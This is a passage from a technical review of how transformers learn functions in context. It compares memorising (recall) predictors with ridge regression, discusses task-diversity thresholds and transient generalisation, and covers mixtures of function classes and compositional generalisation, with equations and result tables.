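For the 32 million vectors of the original training run, this comes to about 0.2, hundreds of times the transformer's error after 40 demonstrations. The calculation is generous to the storage hypothesis, because a real model would have to infer the closest stored vector from the demonstrations alone.

They retrained the model on fixed lists of weight vectors, with fresh inputs in every prompt. With 1,000 vectors, the model showed some in-context learning. With 10,000, its error came close to the original model's, even though each vector recurred about 3,200 times. Predicting with the best of the 10,000 stored vectors would have left an error of 0.505. They also limited the number of distinct prompts, so that inputs repeated as well as functions. The model showed some in-context learning with 100,000 distinct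 prompts, and its error came close to the original model's with a million.

This rules out a model that picks a single stored vector, but not one that blends several, because a blend can lie closer to the true vector than any of the stored vectors it combines. Testing whether the model blends requires knowing how well the best possible blend would do.

### Recall and ridge regression as rivals

Raventós and colleagues derived that best blend and compared transformers with it. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in 8 dimensions and kept this list of tasks fixed. Each pretraining prompt used a randomly chosen task from the list, with fresh inputs, noise of variance 0.25 and up to 16 input-output pairs. They then tested the transformers on new prompts for the listed tasks and on prompts for new tasks from the same Gaussian.

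Each test has its own Bayes-optimal predictor. For the listed tasks, it is the weighted average from the earlier two-task example, extended to $M$ tasks:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}},$$

where $E_i$ is the sum of task $i$'s squared errors on the demonstrations.

Raventós and colleagues call this predictor the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. "Recall predictor" is more descriptive, since the estimator can only recombine the training tasks. For new tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, which doesn't use the list of training tasks.

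A one-dimensional example shows how differently they behave. Let the list contain only $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, with noise variance 0.25, and let every demonstration have the input $x = 1$. After $n$ demonstrations whose outputs add up to $s$, the two estimates are

$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \tanh\left(\frac{s}{0.25}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{s}{n + 0.25}.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat outside a narrow region around 0. The table gives the estimates when the outputs happen to contain no noise.

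| True task | Demonstrations | Recall | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 2$ (new) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| $w = 2$ (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| $w = 1$ (on the list) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| $w = 1$ (on the list) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the new task, ridge regression approaches 2 as demonstrations are added, while the recall predictor stays at 1 no matter how many there are. On the listed task, the recall predictor is correct almost immediately, but ridge regression is still approaching the correct value after four demonstrations.

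### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the recall predictor. The transformer was near-optimal on listed tasks and poor on new ones. With longer lists, its errors moved towards those of ridge regression on both kinds of task, and it did much better than the recall predictor on new tasks.

For a fixed amount of training, this change is gradual. A sharper boundary appeared when Raventós and colleagues held the list fixed and increased the amount of training data. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training pushed the model towards recall. Above it, more training brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, both on listed tasks and on new ones, even though each listed task was repeated more often. This is called the task-diversity threshold, where task diversity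 means the number of distinct tasks. Tasks still repeat often near the threshold. In the standard run of 128 million prompts, a model trained on $2^{15}$ tasks sees each one about 3,900 times.

The threshold stayed the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps. A smaller transformer, with 4 layers instead of 8, had a lower threshold of about $2^{11.5}$ tasks (roughly 2,900), and training it on eight times as much data did not change the threshold.

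The network may be unable to store the larger lists precisely. Simple imprecision of this kind can't explain the result, although other limits on storage might. A model that remembered the list imprecisely would behave like a recall predictor that treats each known task as a small region instead of a point, which makes it better at handling new tasks. Raventós and colleagues built this smoothed predictor and chose the amount of smoothing that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it from $2^{13}$ tasks onwards.

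Several other factors moved the threshold:

- It rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks as the dimension went from 8 to 16 to 32. That is modest growth, since the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with dimension.
- Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, lowered it, but the resulting models were less accurate.
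- Extra layers or wider vectors raised it in the small transformer. Widening the larger one had no effect.

### Why success on new tasks means a worse training loss

The recall predictor is the best possible predictor for the prompts used in pretraining. For any other predictor $f$, the average squared error on those prompts splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{recall}} - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_{\text{recall}})^2\big].$$

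Training cannot remove the first part, and the second is a penalty for differing from the recall predictor. In the one-dimensional example, when the task is on the list, the squared error in the estimated weight after one demonstration, averaged over the noise, is about 0.07 for recall and 0.20 for ridge regression. A transformer that fully minimised its training loss would therefore match the recall predictor, so one that does better than recall on new tasks has not fully minimised that loss.

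A model could imitate recall on prompts that look like listed tasks and use ridge regression on all others. This would barely raise its pretraining error, because pretraining rarely produces those other prompts. The transformers in this experiment did not do this. At high task diversity, they had higher error than the recall predictor even on the listed tasks, so they lost accuracy on the training distribution while gaining it on other tasks.

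Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian", meaning it is not Bayes-optimal for the tasks in pretraining. The label is correct in that narrow sense, but ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor, with a Gaussian prior over all weight vectors. Surprisingly, the model behaves as though it had this Gaussian prior even though its training data came from a finite list of tasks.

### Loss against complexity

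Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replied that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on our assumptions about the learner. They treat pretraining as a choice between two predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every task comes from the training list, and the generalising predictor assumes that tasks come from the distribution the list was drawn from. In linear regression, these are the recall predictor and ridge regression.

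They trained transformers in three settings, each with a fixed list of tasks:

- In "balls and urns", each sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn, and the model predicts the type of the next ball. The memorising predictor averages over the urns on the list. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type so far and adds one to every count.
- Linear regression follows Raventós and colleagues, with less noise.
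- In classification, the prompt contains noisy items with labels, then another noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor identifies the item from its stored list and ignores the demonstrations. The generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the prompt.

In all three, the transformers' predictions moved between the memorising and generalising predictors as the researchers varied the number of tasks and the length of training. To explain which predictor prevails, they write the log of the odds in favour of memorising, after $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, as

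$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta C(M).$$

$\Delta L$ is the amount by which the memorising predictor has the lower loss on training sequences. $\Delta C$ is its extra complexity:

$$\Delta C(M) = \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this length in general, so the researchers compress each predictor's code and data with standard tools and take the smallest result. The memorising program must include every task, so its length grows with $M$, while the generalising program's length stays the same.

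The transformer's predicted output is then a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler generalising predictor gets more weight. As training continues, the loss term grows and the weight eventually shifts towards memorising. A longer list raises the complexity of memorising and usually reduces its advantage in loss, so the shift happens later.

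The researchers fitted the formula's three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of transformers at some combinations of $N$ and $M$, then predicted outputs at others. Across 72 grids of training conditions, with 11 training runs in each, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs on linear regression. They agreed with the transformers 92% of the time on classification and had a rank correlation of 0.97 on balls and urns. Transformers with wider layers memorised more, and their fits had a smaller penalty on complexity.

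The fit is impressive for three parameters, but it covers only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave predictions on new tasks to future work. In three of the classification conditions, the complexity estimate failed, and they corrected it by multiplying the size of the generalising program by five. The exponents also matter for the dispute over the word "Bayesian". An ideal Bayesian learner would accumulate evidence in proportion to the data, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and the standard prior over programs has $\beta = 1$. When they removed $\alpha$, the predicted switch to memorising came much too fast, and when they removed $\beta$, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily.

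They therefore conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one assumes a bias towards simplicity and a learner that uses its data inefficiently. This is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured. The disagreement is mostly about whether to place the prior on tasks or on whole predictors. The new account's main advantage is that it predicts when a transformer will generalise, which the label "non-Bayesian" does not.

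### Generalisation that fades with training

One consequence of the formula is that a model can generalise to new tasks early in training and lose the ability later. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described this in 2023, and it is now known as transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced it in all three settings at intermediate numbers of tasks. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the predicted time of the switch:

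$$N^*(M) = \left[\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The switching time grows faster than linearly with $M$, and the times measured in the balls and urns task largely matched the prediction. If the two predictors become almost identical on the training tasks, $\Delta L$ approaches 0 and the switch may never happen.

Raventós and colleagues had observed the same pattern below their threshold. The small transformer's predictions on new tasks first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. For lists of up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the number of training steps before the closest approach grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks in the list. For lists of more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge regression kept falling for as long as they trained, up to 2 million steps. They took this difference as evidence that the threshold is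 real and not a result of stopping training too early.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute the idea that a model above the threshold only becomes more like the generalising predictor. Their evidence uses a relative measure, which compares the model's distance from each predictor. Suppose its distance from ridge regression falls from 5 to 4 while its distance from recall falls from 9 to 6. The model has moved closer to both, but its distance from recall has fallen more, so by the relative measure it has moved towards recall. They found this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks, and expect the absolute distance from ridge regression to start rising too with enough training.

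This falls short of a refutation. The absolute distance to ridge regression fell in their experiment, as Raventós and colleagues had reported. Their experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would fall forever, but only by extrapolating a trend. The same doubt applies to Garg and colleagues' model trained on 10,000 functions. That is fewer than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found in 16 and 32 dimensions, so the model's success after 500,000 steps might not have survived much longer training. This is only a possibility, because the noise and architecture differ between the studies.

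Two studies from 2026 give evidence on whether generalisation always fades. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* used Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The time the transformer took to memorise a list of $M$ chains grew roughly as $(M^* - M)^{-2}$, with $M^*$ near 7,000, so the time would become infinite at $M^*$. A separate measurement supports a limit of about this size. With more than about 256 chains, the transformer memorised only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. The study therefore hypothesises that generalisation lasts when the diversity of chains is above a critical level.

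Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, reach a different conclusion for what is essentially the balls-and-urns setting. Their data are documents whose tokens all come from one of $M$ topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. A learner that uses the data as well as possible still falls short of the ideal memorising predictor. With $N$ documents of $T$ tokens each, its average excess loss is approximately

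$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

The numerator counts the free probabilities in the topic list, so the excess loss depends on how many training tokens there are for each probability the learner has to estimate. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, the list contains 15,872 free probabilities. Training on 12,400 documents of 128 tokens each provides 100 tokens per free probability, which gives an excess loss of 0.005.

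The amount of data the generalising predictor needs depends on $V$ but not on $M$, because it only has to turn counts into probabilities. It therefore appears first when there are many topics, and the period before memorisation grows with the number of topics. Trained transformers followed both predicted timescales, and the predictions used no fitted parameters. This improves on Wurgaft and colleagues' account, which had to assume a complexity penalty and fit its strength.

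According to this theory, any sufficiently expressive and well-optimised model eventually memorises a finite list of tasks, so training on more tasks prolongs generalisation but never makes it permanent. The Markov chain result need not contradict this, because a real transformer has finite capacity and imperfect training, and may never memorise a list beyond some length. That length would depend on the network and the training method as well as on the tasks.

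### Generalisation as an unfinished form of memorisation

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers one explanation of why incomplete training leads to ridge regression rather than to another predictor that falls short of recall. It uses a kernel machine, a much simpler learner than a transformer. A kernel machine compares a new prompt with the training prompts through a fixed similarity function and combines their known answers accordingly. Unlike a transformer, it cannot do feature learning, which means changing how it represents its inputs during training.

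Kernel machines trained on the task of Raventós and colleagues learn the recall predictor piece by piece as the number of training prompts grows, starting with its simplest polynomial terms. At first they learn only the average of the training tasks. They then learn terms of degree three, which multiply the query by a demonstration's input and output, and together these approximate ridge regression. They learn the higher-degree terms last, and these pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. Error on new tasks therefore falls and then rises, so kernel machines show transient generalisation even though they have no internal circuits that could compete with one another. In the main example, with 16 tasks in 5 dimensions, the theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 prompts, and the curves beyond that are purely theoretical.

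In the one-dimensional example, the recall estimate after one demonstration at $x = 1$ with output $y$ is $\tanh(4y)$. The straight line that best approximates this function over the training prompts is $0.8y$, which is the ridge estimate. A learner restricted to straight lines in $y$ would therefore learn ridge regression from just two training tasks, and would handle $w = 2$ quite well.

The tasks $1$ and $-1$ have the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, and the best straight line depends only on these, so it is the same for both. The two differ only in higher moments, such as the average of $w^4$, which is 1 for the list and 3 for the Gaussian. To memorise the tasks, the learner has to pick up these higher moments.

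Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers, which do learn features. They altered the training tasks to remove higher-order statistics while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and memorisation came substantially later. They conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are rather than how many there are. The number still matters indirectly, since a longer random list resembles the Gaussian more closely. A threshold of $2^{14}$ tasks is therefore specific to randomly drawn lists, and a carefully chosen list could be much shorter.

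### When recall ignores the demonstrations

In classification, a model can also answer correctly without using the demonstrations if each item keeps the same label throughout pretraining, which is called in-weight learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, studied it with images of handwritten characters from 1,623 classes. Each prompt had eight labelled images and a query. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes, so that only the demonstrations determined the answer. To test in-weight learning, they kept the original labels and left the query's class out of the demonstrations.

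Standard transformers tended to do well on the test of in-context learning or the test of in-weight learning, and badly on the other. A transformer with 12 layers was better at in-context learning and worse at in-weight learning than one with 4 layers. Enlarging the image encoder's internal representation from 64 to 512 numbers nearly eliminated in-context learning. So enlarging a network can shift the balance towards either ability, depending on which part is enlarged.

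Chen and colleagues traced the conflict to how transformers represent a query. Models that relied on stored labels clearly separated the character classes in their internal representations, while those that relied on the prompt separated queries by the labels in the demonstrations, and few models did both well. When the researchers changed the architecture to encode the demonstrations and the query in separate spaces, the model kept both abilities. This suggests that the trade-off in these experiments comes at least partly from the architecture.

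### How widely the tasks are spread

Task diversity depends on how much the tasks differ, as well as on how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues therefore varied the spread of the tasks instead of their number. The tasks' weight vectors have 10 dimensions and length 1, so they lie on a sphere. During pretraining, the vectors come only from a cap of the sphere, made up of all directions within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. When $\phi$ is 180°, the cap is the whole sphere. The model is tested on vectors from the rest of the sphere, up to the opposite pole.

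For caps of less than about 120°, transformers did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. For larger caps, the error was low and roughly the same in every direction, even though pretraining contained no tasks near the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. As in the experiments with finite lists, the transformer did better than the Bayes-optimal predictor for its pretraining distribution. That predictor gives no weight to tasks outside the cap, so it can never fully recover a task at the opposite pole.

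Specialising also helped when there were few demonstrations. Transformers trained on small caps then beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they needed less information to identify the task. Transformers trained on large caps performed much like least squares.

How far this counts as extrapolation depends on how one measures the gap. In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap already contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the model only has to extend its solution to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the same cap contains 75%. Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° in both cases, which suggests that the angle matters rather than the share of the surface. Changing the number of layers from 2 to 10 didn't move the transition either. But in a small nonlinear regression problem, the angle was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the parameters.

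They then trained 480 models on finite lists, varying both the angle of the cap and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). With too few tasks, models failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With enough tasks but a narrow cap, they handled new tasks only inside it. With enough tasks and a wide enough cap, they succeeded everywhere. A large number of tasks therefore can't make up for a narrow spread.

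Kwon and colleagues have since proved that a simplified model can generalise to tasks with zero probability in pretraining when the training tasks come from several subspaces, and they observed the same in GPT-2. A more general result shows why such success is not guaranteed. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) bounds the error under a test distribution $\rho$ by the error under the pretraining distribution $\pi$:

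$$\text{error}_\rho \;\le\; \max_w \frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)} \times \text{error}_\pi.$$

If some task is 50 times more likely at test than in pretraining, the bound allows an error 50 times larger. Pretraining distributions with heavier tails produce extreme tasks more often, which lowers this ratio for unusual tasks but raises the error on ordinary ones. For tasks outside a cap, $\pi(w)$ is 0 and the ratio is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the error at the opposite pole. The pretraining distribution alone can't explain the transformers' accuracy there, which comes from the way they learn.

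## What happens when a prompt comes from a mixture of classes, or from none of them?

In most of the experiments so far, pretraining used a single function class, and the model only had to infer from the demonstrations which function in that class had produced them. When pretraining draws on several classes, the model also has to infer the class, a problem statisticians call model selection. A prompt may also come from a function outside all the pretraining classes, in which case no choice among them is correct.

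### Weighing the classes

Suppose that a share $\alpha_1$ of the pretraining prompts comes from class 1 and a share $\alpha_2$ from class 2. Grouping the functions by class splits the Bayes-optimal average for a prompt $P$ in two. Let $m_1(P)$ be the best prediction for someone who knows that the function comes from class 1, and $m_2(P)$ the same for class 2. Then Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, show that the best prediction is

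$$m(P) = \beta_1\, m_1(P) + \beta_2\, m_2(P), \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, p_i(P)}{\alpha_1\, p_1(P) + \alpha_2\, p_2(P)}.$$

Here $p_i(P)$ is the probability density of the demonstrations under class $i$, averaged over the functions in the class. A class gains weight when its typical functions would produce outputs like those in the prompt.

For example, let class 1 contain the linear functions with weights $(1, c)$ and class 2 those with weights $(-1, c)$, where $c$ comes from a standard Gaussian. The classes are equally common, and the outputs contain no noise. The first demonstration is $(1,1) \to 0.5$. In class 1 this requires $c = -0.5$, which has a density of 0.352. In class 2 it requires $c = 1.5$, which has a density of 0.130. The posterior probabilities of the classes are therefore 0.73 and 0.27. For the query $(3,1)$, class 1 gives 2.5 and class 2 gives −1.5, so the best prediction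 is 1.42. A second demonstration, $(1,0) \to 1$, rules out class 2 and moves the prediction to 2.5.

Panwar and colleagues tested a larger version of this problem, with 10 weights, of which the first was always 3 in one class and −3 in the other. After each set of demonstrations, they collected the transformer's predictions for 20 further inputs and solved for the weights that those predictions implied. Both the errors and the implied weights matched the formula almost exactly at every prompt length. The first implied weight started near 0, halfway between 3 and −3, and moved towards the correct value as demonstrations accumulated. When two thirds of the pretraining prompts came from the first class, it started at 1, the value given by the formula. They also built prompts in which the first entry of every input was 0, so the demonstrations gave no evidence of the class, and the first implied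 weight stayed at its starting value at every prompt length.

They argue that these results are evidence against a common account of such models, in which the model first recognises the kind of task and then solves it. In the formula, recognising the class and predicting the output are parts of one calculation. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, compared the two accounts more directly. Their tasks came from a fixed list of weight vectors, so the best predictor was the weighted average that the previous section called the recall predictor. They compared a transformer's predictions with this average and with the answer of the single vector that best fitted the demonstrations. With noisy outputs, the transformer was closer to the average in every setting they tried. They also proved that some transformer can compute the average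 exactly.

### Dense and sparse linear functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied a mixture in which the classes overlap. They trained the 9.5-million-parameter architecture of Garg and colleagues on about a billion prompts. Half of the prompts came from dense linear functions of 20 variables, whose coefficients are all Gaussian, and half from sparse ones with two nonzero coefficients. Every sparse function is also a linear function, so the two classes differ only in their task distribution.

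For both dense and sparse functions, this transformer was about as accurate after 16 demonstrations as one pretrained only on that class. Each of the single-class transformers did poorly on the other class. The match held at other prompt lengths and for other proportions of the two classes, with small deviations that shrank with more demonstrations. A mixture of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave similar results. But selection depended on the size of the network. On sparse prompts, transformers with 0.2 and 1.2 million weights were much less accurate than the full-sized one.

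Yadlowsky and colleagues describe the selection as near-optimal, which is right if it means that adding a second class barely worsens the predictions. But their benchmark for sparse functions was a transformer trained on that class alone, and Garg and colleagues' results on 3-sparse functions showed that such a transformer can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor when the prompt is short.

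They then varied the number of nonzero weights in the test functions from very few to all 20. At either end of this range, the mixture-trained transformer made nearly the same predictions as the matching single-class transformer. With about four nonzero weights, its predictions lay between those of the two single-class transformers.

The transformer's prediction resembles a posterior average, but it blends the two classes where the exact formula would not. The outputs contained no noise, and no function with two nonzero weights can reproduce 16 exact outputs of a function with four. The formula would therefore give the sparse class a probability of 0 and use only the dense class's prediction. The transformer's blend is closer to what the formula would give if the outputs were slightly noisy.

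A transformer trained on a mixture can also fail to select between classes. When Panwar and colleagues first mixed dense functions with 3-sparse ones, the transformer used least squares for both. The outputs of the dense functions had a variance of 20 and those of the sparse functions a variance of 3, so errors on dense prompts dominated the training loss. Rescaling the outputs to equal variance fixed this, as did raising the share of sparse prompts to 87%, which roughly balances the two contributions to the loss ($0.87 \times 3 \approx 0.13 \times 20$). Without a curriculum, the transformer trained on this unequal mixture still followed least squares after 500,000 steps but had learned to handle both classes by 800,000. Yadlowsky and colleagues had equalised the variances from the start.

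With the outputs rescaled, transformers also handled mixtures of linear functions with decision trees, and of decision trees with neural networks. The Bayes-optimal predictor for these mixtures is hard to compute, so the evidence is instead that each transformer did about as well as one trained on a single class.

### Adding functions within one prompt

The intermediate predictions suggested that transformers might be able to combine the classes they know. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues turned to functions of one variable and pretrained a transformer on an equal mixture of linear functions and sinusoids of the form $b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$. It predicted well on prompts from either class. They then gave it demonstrations of a weighted sum,

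$$f(x) = \lambda\, g(x) + (1-\lambda)\, h(x),$$

where $g$ is linear, $h$ is a sinusoid and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When one part dominated the sum, the predictions were reasonable. When both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and the demonstrations gave no support for them. A transformer pretrained only on linear functions did at least approximate the line of best fit.

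Mixing classes is easy to confuse with adding functions because both use two weights that sum to 1. In a mixture, the weights are probabilities, and each prompt comes from one function, either linear or a sinusoid. In a sum, both parts contribute to every output. A model can therefore train on any number of prompts from the mixture without training on a sum.

Averaging over classes does not produce the sum either. Suppose the true function is $x + \cos(2\pi x)$, and the demonstrations are $1 \to 2$ and $0.5 \to -0.5$. The best fit of the form $ax$ is $1.4x$, and the best fit of the form $b\cos(2\pi x)$ is $1.25\cos(2\pi x)$. For the query $x = 2$ these give 2.8 and 1.25, and any weighted average lies between them, but the correct answer is 3. The average is wrong because each function was fitted to the whole output instead of to one part of the sum. A learner that considered functions of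 the form $ax + b\cos(2\pi x)$ would find $a = b = 1$ from the same two demonstrations.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested sinusoids with unusual frequencies. In pretraining, the frequency $\omega$ came from a distribution with mean 1, and fewer than one draw in 10 million fell below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions remained good at moderately rare frequencies but deteriorated sharply at rarer ones.

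The two failures have different causes. The sum has zero probability in pretraining, so even a perfect predictor for the pretraining distribution need not get it right. The extreme frequencies have some probability, and because the outputs are noiseless, a perfect predictor could identify the sinusoid from a handful of demonstrations, however rare its frequency. The transformer does worse than that predictor, but its errors on such prompts add very little to the training loss because the prompts almost never occur.

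### Where models depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor

Panwar and colleagues compared transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor, or with a strong substitute, on many other function classes. Where the researchers could compute the optimum exactly, the transformers usually matched it closely. The match was also close on two linear problems where the researchers estimated the optimum by random sampling. One problem had weights of only 1 and −1, and the other had weights that form a low-rank matrix.

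Their experiment with sums of sine and cosine waves shows how the pretraining distribution affects a model's predictions when it has few demonstrations. A transformer pretrained on one class, in which all ten frequencies were equally prominent, showed no bias towards any frequency after two demonstrations. They pretrained another on a mixture of ten classes, where the first contained only the lowest frequency, the second the lowest two, and so on. Because the lowest frequency occurred in all ten classes and the highest in only one, this transformer was biased towards low frequencies when it had few demonstrations. A mixture built the other way round, with five frequencies, produced a bias towards high ones. The apparent bias towards simple functions therefore came from the pretraining data, not from the transformer itself.

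Some departures occurred because the problem was too hard for the network. Transformers learned weighted sums of fixed, randomly chosen cosine waves well with one or four input variables, but with ten their error was far above the optimum and barely fell after about 15 demonstrations. On a class of step-like functions, the standard network had an error of 0.18 after 32 demonstrations, compared with an optimum of 0.07. A network with twice as many layers and wider vectors reached the optimum.

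In another experiment, transformers did better on new functions than the optimal predictor for their pretraining mixture would have. With ten input variables, there are 55 products of the form $x_i x_j$, counting squares. Panwar and colleagues defined each class as all weighted sums of 10 of these products. They pretrained transformers on $K$ such classes, with $K$ from 10 to 5,000, and tested them on classes built from other choices of 10 products. The optimal predictor for the pretraining mixture would assign those classes zero prior probability.

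With small $K$, the transformers did poorly on new classes. As $K$ grew, they improved and came to resemble Lasso applied to all 55 products, which doesn't require knowing which 10 are in use. Meanwhile, their accuracy on the pretraining classes declined until it matched their accuracy on new ones. Raventós and colleagues found the same trade-off for lists of individual tasks rather than classes. Longer training again led to a loss of generalisation.

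There are about 29 billion ways to choose 10 products out of 55, so even 5,000 classes are a tiny fraction of them. Covering the individual products takes far fewer classes. With 10 random classes, about 7 of the 55 products would be missing on average, whereas with 100 classes nearly every product would appear many times. Part of the failure at small $K$ may therefore come from products missing from the training classes, and only part from unfamiliar combinations of products that were included.

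### Training on some combinations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested directly whether a few trained combinations help with others. They use the word "task" for a whole function class and "problem" for a family of classes, such as all sums of two base functions. In their terms, a model can generalise at three levels:

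- Within a task, it predicts new functions from a class it trained on.
- Within a problem, it predicts new combinations after training on the base functions and some of the combinations.
- Across problems, it predicts combinations after training on the base functions alone.

The base classes were multiples of $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$. One transformer trained on these four and on $\sin 3x$. Another trained on the same four and on sums of a multiple of $\sin x$ and a multiple of $\sin 2x$. Both had the same amount of training data and were accurate on new functions from the base classes. The table gives their average squared errors on sums, for the 31st to 40th points in the prompt.

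| Sum of multiples of | Trained without sums | Trained with sin x + sin 2x |
|---|---|---|
| sin x, sin 2x | 0.0394 | 0.0001 (trained) |
| sin x, cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| sin x, cos 2x | 0.0608 | 0.0002 |
| cos x, sin 2x | 0.0470 | 0.0053 |
| cos x, cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 |
| sin 2x, cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| all four | 0.1840 | 0.0007 |

Training on one sum lowered the error on five of the six untrained sums, often by a factor of ten or more. Zhang and colleagues' reported averages include the trained sum, but excluding it changes little, and the average error still falls from 0.051 to 0.0017.

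The constants that Zhang and colleagues added to the base functions, −0.5 for frequency 1 and +1 for frequency 2, could account for some of this. If a sum inherits the constants of its parts, every sum of one function from each frequency has a constant of +0.5. Only the transformer trained on one of these sums had that constant in its training data. But the constant can't explain why the error fell the most on the sum of all four functions. That sum's constant would be +1, which both transformers had in their training data from the base functions.

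Products were harder. A transformer trained on four products had errors between 0.00002 and 0.0001 on those four. On the other three, its errors were between 0.002 and 0.007, compared with 0.009 to 0.051 for the transformer trained on no products. Compositions, in which the output of one function is the input of another, were harder still. The average error was 0.033 with either no trained compositions or one, 0.034 with two and 0.016 with four, compared with 0.063 for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the inner function, which changes the distribution of inputs that the outer function receives.

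Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on number pairs written as text. Despite its extensive pretraining on text, the model could learn new compositions from demonstrations only if the fine-tuning data had included other compositions. They found a weaker version of the pattern when Llama 2 had to carry out requests by calling software tools. On requests that needed several tools, a model fine-tuned on single-tool examples scored 24.1% without demonstrations and 26.3% with them. A model fine-tuned on multi-tool examples, none of which used the tool combinations in the test, scored 29.0% without demonstrations and 32.0% with them. Demonstrations helped the second model slightly more, but it already led by 4.9 percentage points without them.

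### Coverage or composition?

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the pretraining data cover the space of functions than on any general ability to extend beyond those data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn new combinations if suitable training data bring out this ability.

If coverage determines performance, a model's error should depend on how close the test function is to functions from pretraining. Training on one sum should help with that sum and similar functions, but help little with others. If a model can learn composition from data, a few examples of an operation such as addition should lower its error on other functions built with that operation, even ones unlike the training examples.

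The failure on sums of linear functions and sinusoids is compatible with both readings, because pretraining contained no sums. The failure on rare frequencies supports the coverage reading, since it involves no combination. The results of Zhang and colleagues on sums favour the composition reading. Training on the sum of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ reduced the error on the sum of $\cos x$ and $\cos 2x$ from 0.0078 to 0.0009, although the two sums share no component. The experiment with 55 products also favours composition, since the model handled new selections of products after training on a tiny fraction of the possible selections.

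Sums, however, are a special case because every sum of the four base functions is linear in its unknown coefficients. A learner that fits all four together by least squares can therefore handle any of them. Training on one sum may have been enough to favour this joint fit over choosing a single base function. That would be useful, but narrower than learning to combine functions in general. It would also explain why the benefit shrank for products and nearly vanished for compositions, which have no such shortcut.

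Tests of composition can also overstate what a model has learned. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply named functions, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, to a string in a given order. The prompt names the functions, so the model doesn't have to infer them from demonstrations. Some orders that look new give the same result as an order from training, and models that output only the final string did well mainly on these. Removing all such overlaps between training and test reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The rarer a function's position or neighbours were in training, the lower the accuracy, even for models that wrote out each intermediate result.

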